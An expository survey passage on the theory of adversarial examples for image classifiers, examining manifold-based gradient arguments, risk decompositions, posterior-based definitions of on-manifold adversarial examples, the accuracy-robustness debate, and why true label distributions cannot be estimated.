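1. The data lie on a manifold M, and both the classifier and the loss are differentiable.
2. Let g(x) = E[L(f(x), y) | x] be the expected loss at x, averaged over the labels that x might have.
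3. Training makes g constant on the part of M near x, and normally close to zero.
4. For any x′ on this part of M, g(x′) − g(x) = 0. By the mean value theorem, the slope of g in the direction from x to x′ is zero somewhere on the straight line between them.
5. As x′ approaches x, this direction becomes tangent to M, and the slope approaches the slope at x itself. The gradient ∇g(x) therefore has no part along M.
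6. An attack that follows the gradient leaves M at a right angle.

The argument depends on step 3, but real losses are only roughly constant along the manifold. Suppose the loss rises by 0.001 for each unit of movement along the manifold, which most people would call constant. If it also rises by only 0.001 per unit in the steepest direction off the manifold, the gradient is at 45 degrees to the manifold. The conclusion holds only if the loss is much steeper off the manifold than along it, and a low loss on the training and test images doesn't show how steep it is elsewhere.

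A perfectly flat loss of zero would cause a different problem. Cross-entropy can't be negative, so every point with zero loss is a minimum, and the gradient there is zero. The argument would then hold only trivially, since an attacker would have no direction to follow. Real networks never quite reach zero loss, so attackers do have a gradient, but its direction depends on the small departures from flatness that step 3 ignores.

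Bordt and colleagues prove that accuracy alone cannot fill this gap. They construct a closed path, half of which runs along one coordinate and half across it, with labels that depend only on that coordinate. A classifier makes no errors on this path, yet its gradient lies along the path at almost half of the points and at right angles to it at almost all the others. The example is consistent with the argument of Stutz and colleagues, because the classifier's output changes along the path and so the loss isn't constant. But it shows that step 3 is a further assumption that good generalization does not guarantee.

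Step 2 also has a gap, because the expected loss "given x" averages over p(y|x), which is undefined off the support. But a gradient that points off the manifold describes how g changes in that direction, and if the manifold is curved, even the straight line in step 4 passes through points where g is undefined.

One repair is to keep the original label y fixed and use L(f(x), y), which is defined for every image and is the loss that attacks maximise. Step 3 then requires this loss to stay constant along the manifold, which can only be right where the label doesn't change. A good classifier's loss for the label "5" has to rise as the image changes from a "5" to a "6", so near a class boundary the classifier's gradient should point partly along the manifold.

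Even if the argument were sound, it would apply only to the gradient at x. The attack in the experiments began at random points around x, so it was off the manifold before its first step. Shamir and colleagues also note that attacks that limit each pixel's change usually enlarge tiny changes in background pixels to the same size as changes in important pixels. This turns the perturbation away from the gradient and makes it look like random noise. Adam, the optimiser that Stutz and colleagues used, has a similar effect because it rescales each pixel's step separately.

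### Dividing the risk

An off-manifold example need not lie at a right angle to the manifold from where it started. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, show why this matters. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues whose network came with a guarantee on MNIST.) They assume that the data lie exactly on a smooth manifold and define two kinds of risk:

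- **Normal risk** is the probability that a random input has a misclassified point within distance ε in a direction perpendicular to the manifold.
- **In-manifold risk** is the probability that it has a misclassified point within distance ε on the manifold itself.

They prove that, for small enough ε,

adversarial risk(ε) ≤ ordinary error + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby-normal risk(ε).

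The terms come from projecting an adversarial example x′, which lies within ε of a correctly classified x, onto the nearest point x″ on the manifold. Since x″ is within ε of x′, it is within 2ε of x. If the classifier gets x″ wrong, x has an in-manifold adversarial example. If it gets x″ right, the misclassified point x′ is displaced from x″ in a direction normal to the manifold. Normal risk covers this case when x″ is x itself, and the last term, nearby-normal risk, covers it when x″ is a neighbour of x.

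That last term can't be left out. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the manifold is a line of length 1 in a plane, and the true label is the same everywhere. The classifier is correct on the whole line and for some distance above and below it, but in n slots, each 1/n² wide, its decision boundary dips to ε/2 above the line.

With ε = 0.1 and 100 slots, only 1% of the line lies in a slot, so normal risk is 1%. In-manifold risk is zero. But every point on the line is close to a slot, which an attacker can reach by moving a little sideways and a little up, so adversarial risk is 100%. Searching only along the line and at right angles to it would make this classifier look almost perfectly safe. If normal risk is exactly zero, the last term disappears, and in-manifold risk and ordinary error are enough to bound the total.

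The paper's experiments use points on circles and flat squares. In one experiment, the label depends on which half of a circle a point lies in. A network trained against perpendicular changes, with a budget of 0.2, had an adversarial risk of 12.8% and a normal risk of 0.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' risks follow the corrupted-instance definition, so a correctly labelled point counts as an error if its true class has changed. A classifier that always gave the true label would therefore also have had a risk of 12.8%, because an attacker with this budget can cross the dividing line from 12.8% of the circle. Nearly all the risk measured in this experiment could have come from points that changed class. A circle on a plane also has only one perpendicular dimension at each point, whereas an MNIST digit has about 770.

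### How much space a network gives to a class

These measurements all start from individual images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), instead studied the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9. They sampled this region by starting from random noise images and following the gradient until the probability passed that threshold.

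They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread across, using the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3.

For real CIFAR-10 photographs of a single class, the participation ratio was about 10, and a second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. Samples from the region of a standard network looked like noise, and their participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The second method can only give a lower bound for a region this large, which was 500.

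If a class region spreads in almost every direction, no image can be far from it, which would help explain why small perturbations succeed. Salvatore and colleagues found support for this across 18 networks. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions had, and the further a random image had to move to reach them. Distances from real photographs to the regions followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

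These numbers measure the spread of the samples, not dimension in the strict sense. A network's output varies continuously, so if it assigns an image to a class with a probability above 0.9, that probability stays above 0.9 when every pixel changes slightly. Every region of such images therefore strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network.

People also still recognise a cat when every pixel changes slightly. The figures of 10 and 20 describe the photographs in the dataset, but the labelling oracle's region for "cat" would also include speckled images of cats, which no camera produced. A closer comparison would be between the network's region and everything that people confidently call a cat. The gap would probably still be very large, since people don't see cats in noise.

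The dimensions also don't determine where a particular attack lands. Because of them, a small step in almost any direction can probably reach the wrong region, and almost every such step leaves the data manifold. But the wrong region can also contain real photographs and realistic digits, such as a reshaped "5" that the network classifies as a "6". Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues found some on it.

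Training also changes where attacks land. The most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio, and a few samples from the smallest of these regions were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. This fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that training against adversarial examples raised the share of the gradient along the manifold from 0.31 to 0.68. Both results help to explain why changes designed to fool a robust network tend to look like another class, as Addepalli and colleagues observed.

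## A definition by the true posterior

A small norm bound excludes the reshaped "5", so something other than distance has to establish its label. Stutz and colleagues use the posterior p(y|x) under the true data distribution. They call x′ an on-manifold adversarial example for an input x with label y if x′ is a perturbed version of x such that

f(x′) ≠ y, but p(y|x′) > p(y′|x′) for every other label y′.

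In words, the classifier gives x′ a label other than y, although y is the most probable label for x′. Suppose 90% of the people who write the reshaped digit mean a "5" and 10% mean a "6". A classifier that answers "6" is wrong, and the digit is an on-manifold adversarial example. If closing the gap in the "5" reverses the percentages, "6" is the right answer and the attack has failed.

### What the definition requires

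The definition uses probabilities under what Stutz and colleagues call the "true, unknown data distribution". A generative model or a panel of people can provide evidence about these probabilities, but neither is part of the definition.

The label y is drawn jointly with x from p(x, y). In practice, y is the label recorded in the dataset. The definition doesn't require y to be the most probable label of x itself.

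Ordinary attacks also use the condition f(x′) ≠ y. It does not require the classifier to be right about x, so an image that the classifier already misclassifies can count as its own adversarial example. Stutz and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by attacking only correctly classified images when they compute success rates.

The inequality makes y the Bayes classifier's answer for x′. An on-manifold adversarial example is therefore a point where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier, which makes it a mistake under the error-region definition too. So the Bayes classifier has no on-manifold adversarial examples, however far the attacker moves. Because the inequality is strict, a digit that is exactly as likely to be a "5" as a "6" can't be an adversarial example of either.

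This definition doesn't count some classifier mistakes as adversarial examples. If an attacker turns a "5" into a "6" and the classifier still answers "5", f(x′) equals the original label y, so the first condition fails.

The definition sets no limit on the distance between x and x′, so a misclassified "5" is formally an adversarial example for every other "5" in the dataset. Norm bounds were meant to keep the label fixed, but this definition uses the posterior for that instead. The attack in the experiments limits how far it moves the latent code during the search, though the definition does not require this.

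The definition doesn't refer to a manifold either, despite its name. In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele use the same wording to define adversarial examples in general, and note that the two definitions are identical.

### Where the data have no probability

The definition refers to the manifold only because an input that never occurs has no posterior, so the inequality would be neither true nor false for it. Stutz and colleagues therefore consider only cases where p(x′) is above zero and leave a more general definition to future work.

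Their main paper argues that regular adversarial examples, such as the speckled "5", have exactly zero probability under the data distribution. If so, the general definition oddly doesn't cover them, and in practice it applies to the same images as the on-manifold definition.

The definition can then give different results for an image with zero probability and one with almost zero probability. Suppose that a noisy scanner produced the speckled "5" once in a trillion trillion scans. The image's posterior would then exist and would strongly favour "5", since the scanner would turn a "6" into that image far more rarely. A classifier that answered "6" would have an on-manifold adversarial example, although neither the image nor the classifier had changed.

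The definition also has a technical problem on the support itself. If pixel values vary continuously, every image has probability zero, so "p(x′) > 0" must refer to a density. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, point out in a footnote that the posterior is then defined only "almost everywhere". One could change it from 0.9 to 0.1 at a single image without altering the probability of any event. Because the definition depends on the posterior at single images, it needs a further assumption, such as that the posterior varies smoothly along the manifold. That seems reasonable for handwriting, where a slight change to a stroke barely affects what people are likely to have meant.

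### Two points a small step apart

The supplement tests the definition on a very simple problem with two equally common classes. Every input of class 1 is the number 0, and every input of class −1 is the number ε, which can be arbitrarily small.

A classifier that puts its boundary halfway between the two is always right. Yet its risk is 100% under the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original label, because an attacker who can move an input by ε can turn 0 into ε and change the answer. A classifier that always answers 1 has a lower risk, 50%, although it is wrong on half the data.

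Under the true posterior, by contrast, the altered input is not an adversarial example. At ε, the probability of class 1 is 0 and the probability of class −1 is 1, so the altered input belongs to class −1 and the classifier's new prediction is correct.

Keeping the original label changes the problem. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) describes this as giving each input's label to all its neighbours, and proves that it raises the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach. In the two-point problem, suppose each input's label spreads evenly over everything within ε of it. Half of all inputs now lie between 0 and ε, where the classes overlap and the two labels are equally likely, so the Bayes error rises from zero to 25%.

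The posterior definition has its own weakness here, because it doesn't cover any point between 0 and ε. A classifier that outputs 1 at exactly 0 and −1 everywhere else is always right on the data, but moving an input from 0 by a thousandth of ε changes its output. Most people would call that a failure. The posterior is undefined at the altered point, so the definition doesn't distinguish this classifier from the one with its boundary in the middle.

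### The dispute over accuracy and robustness

Stutz and colleagues use the two-point problem to prepare a reply to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). That paper constructs a problem on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. If d is 10,000 and η is 3/√d, the mean is only 0.03 away from zero, so one weak feature is almost useless by itself. But the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches the label more than 99% of the time.

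The attacker can change each feature by 2η, which is 0.06 here. Moving every weak feature that far against the label changes its mean from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ on attacked inputs. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

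Stutz and colleagues reply that the attack changes the true label. In their two-feature version, the first feature equals the label y 90% of the time, and the second is normally distributed with mean 3y. They take an input with label 1 and features −1 and 3, and the attacker lowers the second feature by 6, to −3.

Before the attack, label 1 was overwhelmingly probable. Afterwards, the first feature favours −1 by 9 to 1, and the second favours it by e¹⁸ to 1, or about 66 million to 1. The features are independent given the label, so these odds multiply, and the posterior odds against the original label are about 590 million to 1. Even if the first feature had been 1, they would have been about 7 million to 1. A classifier that switches to −1 is therefore giving the most probable label, so the altered input isn't adversarial by the posterior definition.

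In the small version, the attack moves one feature by six standard deviations, which hardly looks subtle. The same budget would also let the attacker reverse the first feature, which takes a change of only 2, so the robust classifier from the original problem would no longer be robust. The reply doesn't depend on this simplification, though, because the weak features in the original problem affect the posterior only through their sum. With η = 3/√d, that sum divided by √d is normally distributed with mean 3y and standard deviation 1, exactly like the second feature in the small version.

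The calculation for the original problem is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the original label. The strong feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, when it agrees with that label, and −2.9 when it doesn't. For an input with label 1, a weak feature with value v contributes 2ηv. After the attack, the weak features' total contribution has a mean of −2dη² and a standard deviation of 2η√d.

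| Size of η | Accuracy from averaging the weak features | Mean log-odds from weak features after the attack | Standard deviation | Attacked inputs whose original label is still more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/√d | 97.7% | −8 | 4 | 10% |
| 3/√d | 99.9% | −18 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 4/√d | 99.997% | −32 | 8 | 0.01% |

Tsipras and colleagues say that a signal of 3/√d is enough for accuracy above 99%, and one of their theorems assumes a signal of at least 4/√d. The first row shows a weaker signal for comparison. In every row, the attack changes the most probable label of most inputs, but not all.

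The last column is also the Bayes classifier's accuracy on attacked inputs when the original label counts as correct. With η = 3/√d, the classifier is right on 99.9% of ordinary inputs and 0.6% of attacked ones. It is very fragile by this measure, but it has no adversarial examples under the posterior definition.

A classifier can be 99.9% accurate and still be easy to fool under the posterior definition. Consider one that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one. An attacker can stop as soon as the average changes sign, when the weak features barely favour the wrong label. If the strong feature agrees with the original label, as it does for 95% of inputs, the original label is still more probable, by nearly 19 to 1. The averaging classifier gets the perturbed input wrong, so the input is an adversarial example by this definition too. With η = 3/√d, the attacker can do this to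 about 95% of inputs. The definition does remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the Bayes classifier has both.

### What the label is a fact about

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, also blame the apparent trade-off on the definition. Their alternative relies on a base classifier g, which supplies the correct label of every input. A change δ within the norm bound is adversarial if

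f(x) = g(x) = g(x + δ), but f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

Unlike Stutz and colleagues, they require f to classify the original correctly, and they compare f's label for the altered input with the label g gives the original, not the one in the dataset. They prove that if g is a Bayes classifier, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of this adversarial risk always yields a Bayes classifier, so robustness doesn't require giving up accuracy. Without the requirement that g(x + δ) equals g(x), the result needs the extra assumption that the most probable label almost never changes within the norm bound. The problem in Tsipras and colleagues' paper violates that assumption for nearly every input.

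But Tsipras and colleagues deliberately keep the original label. They aim to minimise the loss against that label under the worst allowed change to the input, which is the right aim for many uses. Suppose a spammer slightly alters hundreds of words so that a message has the statistics of ordinary mail. Even if 99.9% of untampered messages with those statistics are legitimate, this one is still spam, because its label depends on who sent it and why. The posterior p(y|x′) describes only untampered data, so it is wrong in exactly the situation the filter's owner cares about.

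Whether an invisible change to an image can affect the probability of each label depends on how the label is decided. If annotators label photographs by looking at them, a change that none of them can see can hardly affect those probabilities. Suggala and colleagues reason this way when they suggest that human vision is the Bayes classifier for tasks where people supply the labels. But a label can also record something that people can't see in the image, such as the result of a biopsy on the tissue in a scan. Faint patterns might then be evidence about the label, and altering them could change the most probable diagnosis even though no radiologist could see a difference.

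Tsipras and colleagues think something like this may happen even on standard benchmarks. They suggest that models sometimes beat people by using brittle features that people ignore. If they are right, the posterior and the labelling oracle can disagree about images that do occur, and a definition has to be based on one or the other. Stutz and colleagues choose the posterior, and they acknowledge that their objection "explicitly depends" on this choice and that other definitions may lead to other conclusions.

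How much the dispute matters for real images depends on how often small changes alter their true labels. Training against attacks lowers accuracy in practice. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues' network fell from 92.2% to 79.6% on unaltered images when they trained it against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) still describes this as a troubling trade-off. But according to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), very close images of different classes are so rare that none appear in the test sets it examined. It concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. If the classes are that far apart, the posterior and the original label will nearly always agree about the altered image when the bound is small. Changed labels would then explain little of the lost accuracy, and the more likely cause would be how researchers train the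 networks.

### Ambiguous digits

In the examples so far, the posterior has strongly favored one label. Suppose instead that an altered digit has a 51% probability of being a "5" and a 49% probability of being a "6". If the original was a "5" and the classifier answers "6", the definition counts this as an adversarial example, just as it would if the probability of "5" were 99.9%. Yet if people produced this exact image 100 times, "6" would be right about 49 times, and "5", the best possible answer, only about 51 times.

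Such a verdict is also sensitive to small changes in how common each digit is. If sixes became 5% more common than fives, the most probable label would switch to "6" and the image would no longer be an adversarial example. The definition could avoid this by requiring a margin, for instance that y has a posterior of at least 90% at x′. An image would then count only if the classifier's answer was clearly wrong, but the threshold would be arbitrary and the definition would ignore mistakes on moderately ambiguous digits.

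A second difficulty arises when the original's label isn't its most probable one. In the invented table of 1,000 fives and sixes, 400 digits had a closed gap, and the writers of 50 of them meant a "5". If x is one of those 50, its label y is "5". A classifier that answers "6" disagrees with that label, but the posterior of "5" is 12.5%, so x isn't an adversarial example of itself. That seems right, since "6" is the best answer for a digit with a closed gap.

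Suppose an attacker opens the gap wide, which raises the posterior of "5" to 86%, but the classifier still answers "6". The altered digit x′ is an on-manifold adversarial example for x, because "5" is both the recorded label and the most probable label of x′. But the most probable label has changed from "6" to "5", and the classifier is wrong because it kept answering "6". If people read each digit as its more probable label, this would be an invariance example in Tramèr and colleagues' terms.

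It is just as awkward when the attacker makes a tiny change that leaves the gap closed. The most probable label is "6" before and after, so the digit's meaning hasn't changed. But the result violates Stutz and colleagues' definition, because "5" isn't its most probable label, and they write that any example violating their definition has changed its actual, true label. The simplest repair is to use the most probable label of x in place of the recorded one, as Suggala and colleagues do when g is the Bayes classifier.

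### Overlapping class manifolds

If the class manifolds never meet, the posterior gives the same labels as a simpler rule, under which an altered "5" keeps its label as long as it stays on the class manifold of the fives.

They come apart where the classes overlap. In the invented table, 10% of fives have a closed gap, so an attacker who closes the gap of a "5" stays on the class manifold of the fives. But 70% of sixes have a closed gap too, and the posterior of "6" is 87.5%. Membership requires only that p(x′|5) is above zero, whereas the definition requires

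p(x′|5) · p(5) > p(x′|6) · p(6).

To check the second condition, one has to know how often people write sixes that look the same and how common each digit is, as well as looking at the fives.

*OMG-ATTACK* (Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano, 2023) defines on-manifold attacks by membership in a data manifold M. For each class y, M_y is the set of images that a hypothetical perfect classifier would accept as belonging to y, and M is the union of these sets. An altered image x′ is an on-manifold adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ y and x′ lies in M.

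The image has to lie somewhere in M, but not in M_y. If an attacker turns a "5" into a perfect "6" and the classifier correctly answers "6", both conditions hold. The formula therefore counts a correct answer as a successful attack, which the posterior definition was meant to prevent. In practice, Bar Tal and colleagues also rely on a norm bound on the change to keep the label fixed. They note that per-class manifolds are hard to use without class labels, and their attack trains without them.

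Requiring x′ to lie in M_y would solve this problem, except where the classes overlap. It is unclear how a yes-or-no test should treat a digit that is 51% likely to be a "5" and 49% likely to be a "6". If the perfect classifiers accept it both as a "5" and as a "6", either answer could be called an error, depending on which digit the attacker started from.

A perfect classifier for fives would presumably also accept the speckled "5", since any reader can recognize it. The image would then lie in M_5, and the regular attack that produced it would count as on-manifold. But an image can show a "5" without looking like real data. The posterior definition distinguishes these properties, because the speckled "5" has no posterior, but for the same reason it can't give the image a label.

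### Giving labels to inputs outside the data

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) fills the gap for two classes by extending the Bayes classifier beyond the support. It divides the support into the region where label 0 is more probable and the region where label 1 is more probable, then assigns any input outside both the label of the closer region.

The definition then requires a classifier's label to stay constant around each input for as far as the extended Bayes classifier's label does. In the two-point problem, the extended labels change halfway between 0 and ε. The classifier that outputs 1 only at exactly 0 now fails, and the one with its boundary at the midpoint passes.

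The required distance varies from place to place, unlike a fixed norm bound. In one of their examples, four data points lie in two columns. The two classes are 0.2 apart in the left column and 1.1 apart in the right. The left column prevents any accurate classifier from satisfying a fixed radius above 0.1, but a radius of 0.1 allows a boundary needlessly close to a point in the right column. The adaptive rule instead requires as much distance as each column allows. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) has the similar goal of finding the most robust classifier that is as accurate as the Bayes classifier.

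The nearest-region rule labels the speckled "5" correctly if the closest real digit is a "5". But it measures closeness with a norm, which can be a poor guide to what an image shows. It also labels every input, so a square of static would get the label of the nearest real digit.

Petersen and Zech define a ground truth g that, like the labelling oracle, gives an input one of two labels, or 0 if the input is irrelevant or nonsensical. Where the data have support, g picks the more probable label, and elsewhere it represents how a person would classify the input. An altered input x′ is adversarial if it lies within a set distance of the original input x, g gives both the same nonzero label, and the classifier is right about x but wrong about x′.

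This definition covers both the speckled "5" and the reshaped "5". It assumes that people's labels never differ from the posterior's on the support, which would fail if Tsipras and colleagues are right about brittle features. It also requires the panel of people that the posterior was supposed to replace.

Petersen and Zech base their discussion on Stutz and colleagues' paper and use g to separate four cases. They say the data exhaust the domain if every possible input either lies in the support or is irrelevant.

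| Is the classifier a Bayes classifier? | Do the data exhaust the domain? | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | Possible, but only outside the support |
| No | Yes | Possible inside the support, but not certain |
| No | No | Possible inside and outside the support |

In the first case, the classifier agrees with g on every relevant input, so it has no adversarial examples. The problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed comes close to this case if we count inputs as relevant only when their strong feature is 1 or −1. The Bayes classifier then has no adversarial examples, whatever its accuracy against the original labels.

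A simplified version of one of the textbook's examples shows how the second case arises. The data lie on a horizontal line through the origin of a plane, and the true label is + to the right of the origin and − to the left, both on the line and off it. A classifier outputs + whenever 0.1 · x₁ + x₂ is positive, where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate and x₂ the vertical one. The classifier is always right on the line, where x₂ is zero, but its boundary is nearly parallel to the line. At the point (0.5, 0), it outputs +, and moving down by 0.051 changes its output to −, although the true label is still +.

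Petersen and Zech would call the lower point an adversarial example. The posterior definition does not apply to it, because no data lie there. More data from the same line couldn't reveal the problem either, since the classifier already makes no mistakes on that line.

In the third case, every relevant input has a posterior, so all the mistakes lie inside the support. An attacker still needs a correctly classified input close to a misclassified one of the same class. If the misclassified inputs are far from the rest of their class, the classifier makes errors but has no adversarial examples within the allowed distance. The definition of Stutz and colleagues sets no such distance, so it would count those errors as on-manifold adversarial examples.

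The textbook's other example has data everywhere in the space except on the true boundary, and its classifier has a straight decision boundary at the wrong angle. Some correctly classified points lie arbitrarily close to misclassified points of the same class, so adversarial examples exist however small the allowed distance is. Petersen and Zech assign this example to the fourth case, but by their definitions it belongs to the third, because no region of the space is without data.

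Real digit classifiers belong to the fourth case. They make mistakes on ordinary handwriting, so they aren't Bayes classifiers. The data also don't cover the whole domain, because people can read speckled digits that nobody ever wrote. If a classifier labels a reshaped "5" as a "6", the mistake is inside the support, and the correct label can be found from the true posterior. The speckled "5" is outside the support, so its label must come from a person or from a rule such as taking the label of the nearest region.

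## Why the true label distribution is not available

The reshaped "5" has a correct label under the posterior definition, but identifying it requires knowing p(y|x′). Four obstacles prevent us from knowing this distribution, and removing one would leave the others in place.

### One label per image

Each image in a dataset has one label, which is a single draw from the posterior, and the same image almost never occurs twice. If a digit is labeled "5", the probability of "5" may have been 0.99 or 0.6, and the dataset records the same label in both cases.

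If no image ever repeats, we can't always distinguish two different label distributions, no matter how much data we have. For example, people might toss a fair coin every time they label an image, so that every posterior is 0.5. Or someone might have tossed a fair coin once for each image, and everyone has used the resulting label since, so that every posterior is 0 or 1. In both cases, the labels in the dataset have no pattern.

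*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a general limit on estimating posteriors from data when there are two classes. It covers methods that use a dataset to compute an interval for the posterior of a new image, where the interval must contain the true value at least 90% of the time, whatever the data distribution. If no single image has a positive probability of occurring, more data cannot make these intervals arbitrarily short. When every posterior is 0.5, their average length is at least 0.9 out of a possible 1, so they rule out almost nothing. The minimum average length is 0.5 when every posterior is 0.9, and 0.05 when every posterior is 0.99.

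Repeated images would make the label distribution easier to estimate. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), the intervals can shrink when the number of distinct inputs is far below the square of the sample size, but not when it is far above. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, and 60,000 squared is 3.6 billion. One estimate of MNIST's dimension is 14. If digits varied in only 14 ways, with ten settings for each, there would be 100 trillion possible digits. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that CIFAR-10's test set contains copies of training images, but two copies of a photograph are far fewer than the many independent labels an estimate would need.

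Assuming that the posterior changes smoothly also helps, because the estimate for one image can then use the labels of similar images. Barber cites the best possible rate for a posterior of limited steepness in d dimensions, at which the error shrinks like n^(−1/(2+d)) for n samples. At that rate, halving the error takes 65,536 times as much data when d = 14, and more than 10^236 times as much when d = 784, with one dimension per pixel.

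The posterior definition requires only the most probable label, not its exact probability. When one label is nearly certain, a single sampled label for each of several similar images is usually enough to identify it. The shortage of labels matters most for ambiguous images, where the two most probable labels have similar probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) can score predictions against exact probabilities only because it uses data constructed to have them.

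### Attacked images are not random samples

A test image has one recorded label, but an altered image has none. The attacker also doesn't choose the altered image at random. Even Barber's very wide intervals contain the true posterior only on average over randomly drawn images, so they may be wrong for 10% of images, and the attacker may choose exactly those images.

Suppose a labelling rule and a classifier each make a mistake on one digit in a thousand, and never on the same digit. The rule is 99.9% accurate on random digits, but only 50% accurate on digits where the two disagree. An attack that uses this rule to check its results returns only digits where the two disagree.

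Among ordinary photographs, selecting images because models fail on them also selects images whose labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that classifiers tend to get wrong, and in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a human annotator judged about 41% of a sample of its labels to be incorrect. An adversarial attack also searches for model failures, so it can select for wrong labels in the same way.

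### Checking the label takes a Bayes classifier

A program that could check the inequality in Stutz and colleagues' definition for any realistic image and any label could be used as a Bayes classifier. Given a new digit, one could try "0", "1", "2" and so on until a label passed, and that label would be the most probable one. The program could then replace the network under test. The definition therefore presupposes the classifier that the network is being trained to approximate.

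Replacing the posterior with a measure of similarity leads to the same circle. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. Their proof that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier starts by using the distance to classify images:

1. Store one correctly labelled example of each class, which means ten images for digits.
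2. Measure the distance from a new image to each of the ten.
3. If the new image is truly a "5", alignment guarantees that the stored "5" is closer than any other stored digit.
4. The label of the nearest stored image is therefore always right.

With an aligned distance, ten labelled images could replace MNIST's 60,000, because the distance would already contain all the knowledge about digits. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can construct an aligned distance by setting it to 0 for two images with the same label and to 1 for any other pair.

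The proof applies to a distance that is correct for every pair of images, so it does not rule out imperfect but useful distances. Despite the circularity, one can still test a weak classifier with a better judge, but the judge's extra knowledge must come from a source other than that classifier.

### Learned substitutes make their own mistakes

Another model's probabilities would be the most convenient substitute for the true label distribution, but they are also estimates from finite data. Ishida and colleagues tested such estimates on synthetic data whose true posteriors they knew. They used a trained network's probabilities to estimate the Bayes error, the lowest possible error rate, and the result tended to be too low in three of four set-ups. They attribute this to overconfidence. If a network gives 0.99 to a label whose true probability is 0.7, the estimated error for that input is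 0.01 instead of 0.3.

Calibrating a model's confidence does not necessarily recover the true label distribution. A model is calibrated if a label is right for 80% of the images to which the model gives it a probability of 80%, and likewise for every other probability. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of two equally common classes that never overlap. A model that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated, because half of all images belong to each class, but the true posterior is 0 or 1 for every image.

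A second network may also share the first one's mistakes. Attacks made for one network often work on another, and Stutz and colleagues note that attackers can exploit this when they cannot access their target. Agreement between two networks on an altered "5" is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Models also do not reliably find the labels that people would question. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used a network's probabilities to look for mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, but the errors it flagged did not match the ones people recognised. The automated judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that the human annotator found.

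Generative models can also produce images that do not lie on the true manifold. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this about their learned models, and give an irregular "A" as an example.

### Asking many people

People know about deer and handwriting from outside the dataset, so they can judge a classifier without having learned from the same images. Many people can also label the same image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected such labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 images into the ten classes with no time limit. An obvious image every 20 trials tested their attention, and the researchers excluded 14 people who did badly on these. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image.

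A soft label gives each label's share of the votes. If 46 of 51 people answer "deer" and five answer "horse", the soft label is 0.90 for deer and 0.10 for horse. Fifty-one votes are plenty when the image is clear, but too few when opinion is almost evenly split. If the true split is 51% to 49%, the standard error from 51 votes is seven percentage points, and it would take about 10,000 votes to be reasonably sure which label leads.

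Zhang and Evans turn soft labels into a measure of label uncertainty. For an image x with recorded label c, it is

LU(x) = 1 − η_c(x) + the largest η_y(x) among the other labels,

where η_y(x) is the share of label y. The deer image scores 1 − 0.90 + 0.10 = 0.20. A score of 0 means that everyone chose the recorded label, 1 means that another label tied with it, and 2 means that everyone chose the same different label. If the shares equal the true posterior, a score below 1 is exactly the condition that Stutz and colleagues place on y.

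More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. The images that the leading robust networks of the time misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

Zhang and Evans use this difference to estimate how robust a classifier could be. If a classifier mislabels 8% of unaltered images, an attacker can succeed on any image that an allowed change can move into the mislabeled region. The classifier is therefore most robust when few other images are near that region. When they searched for the region with the fewest images nearby, without considering labels, they estimated that accuracy could be at most 90% under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. But real classifiers mostly fail on ambiguous images, so Zhang and Evans then required the region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. This lowered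 the limit to about 82%, while the best network reached 66%. A classifier with fewer mistakes, or with mistakes on less ambiguous images, could exceed the limit.
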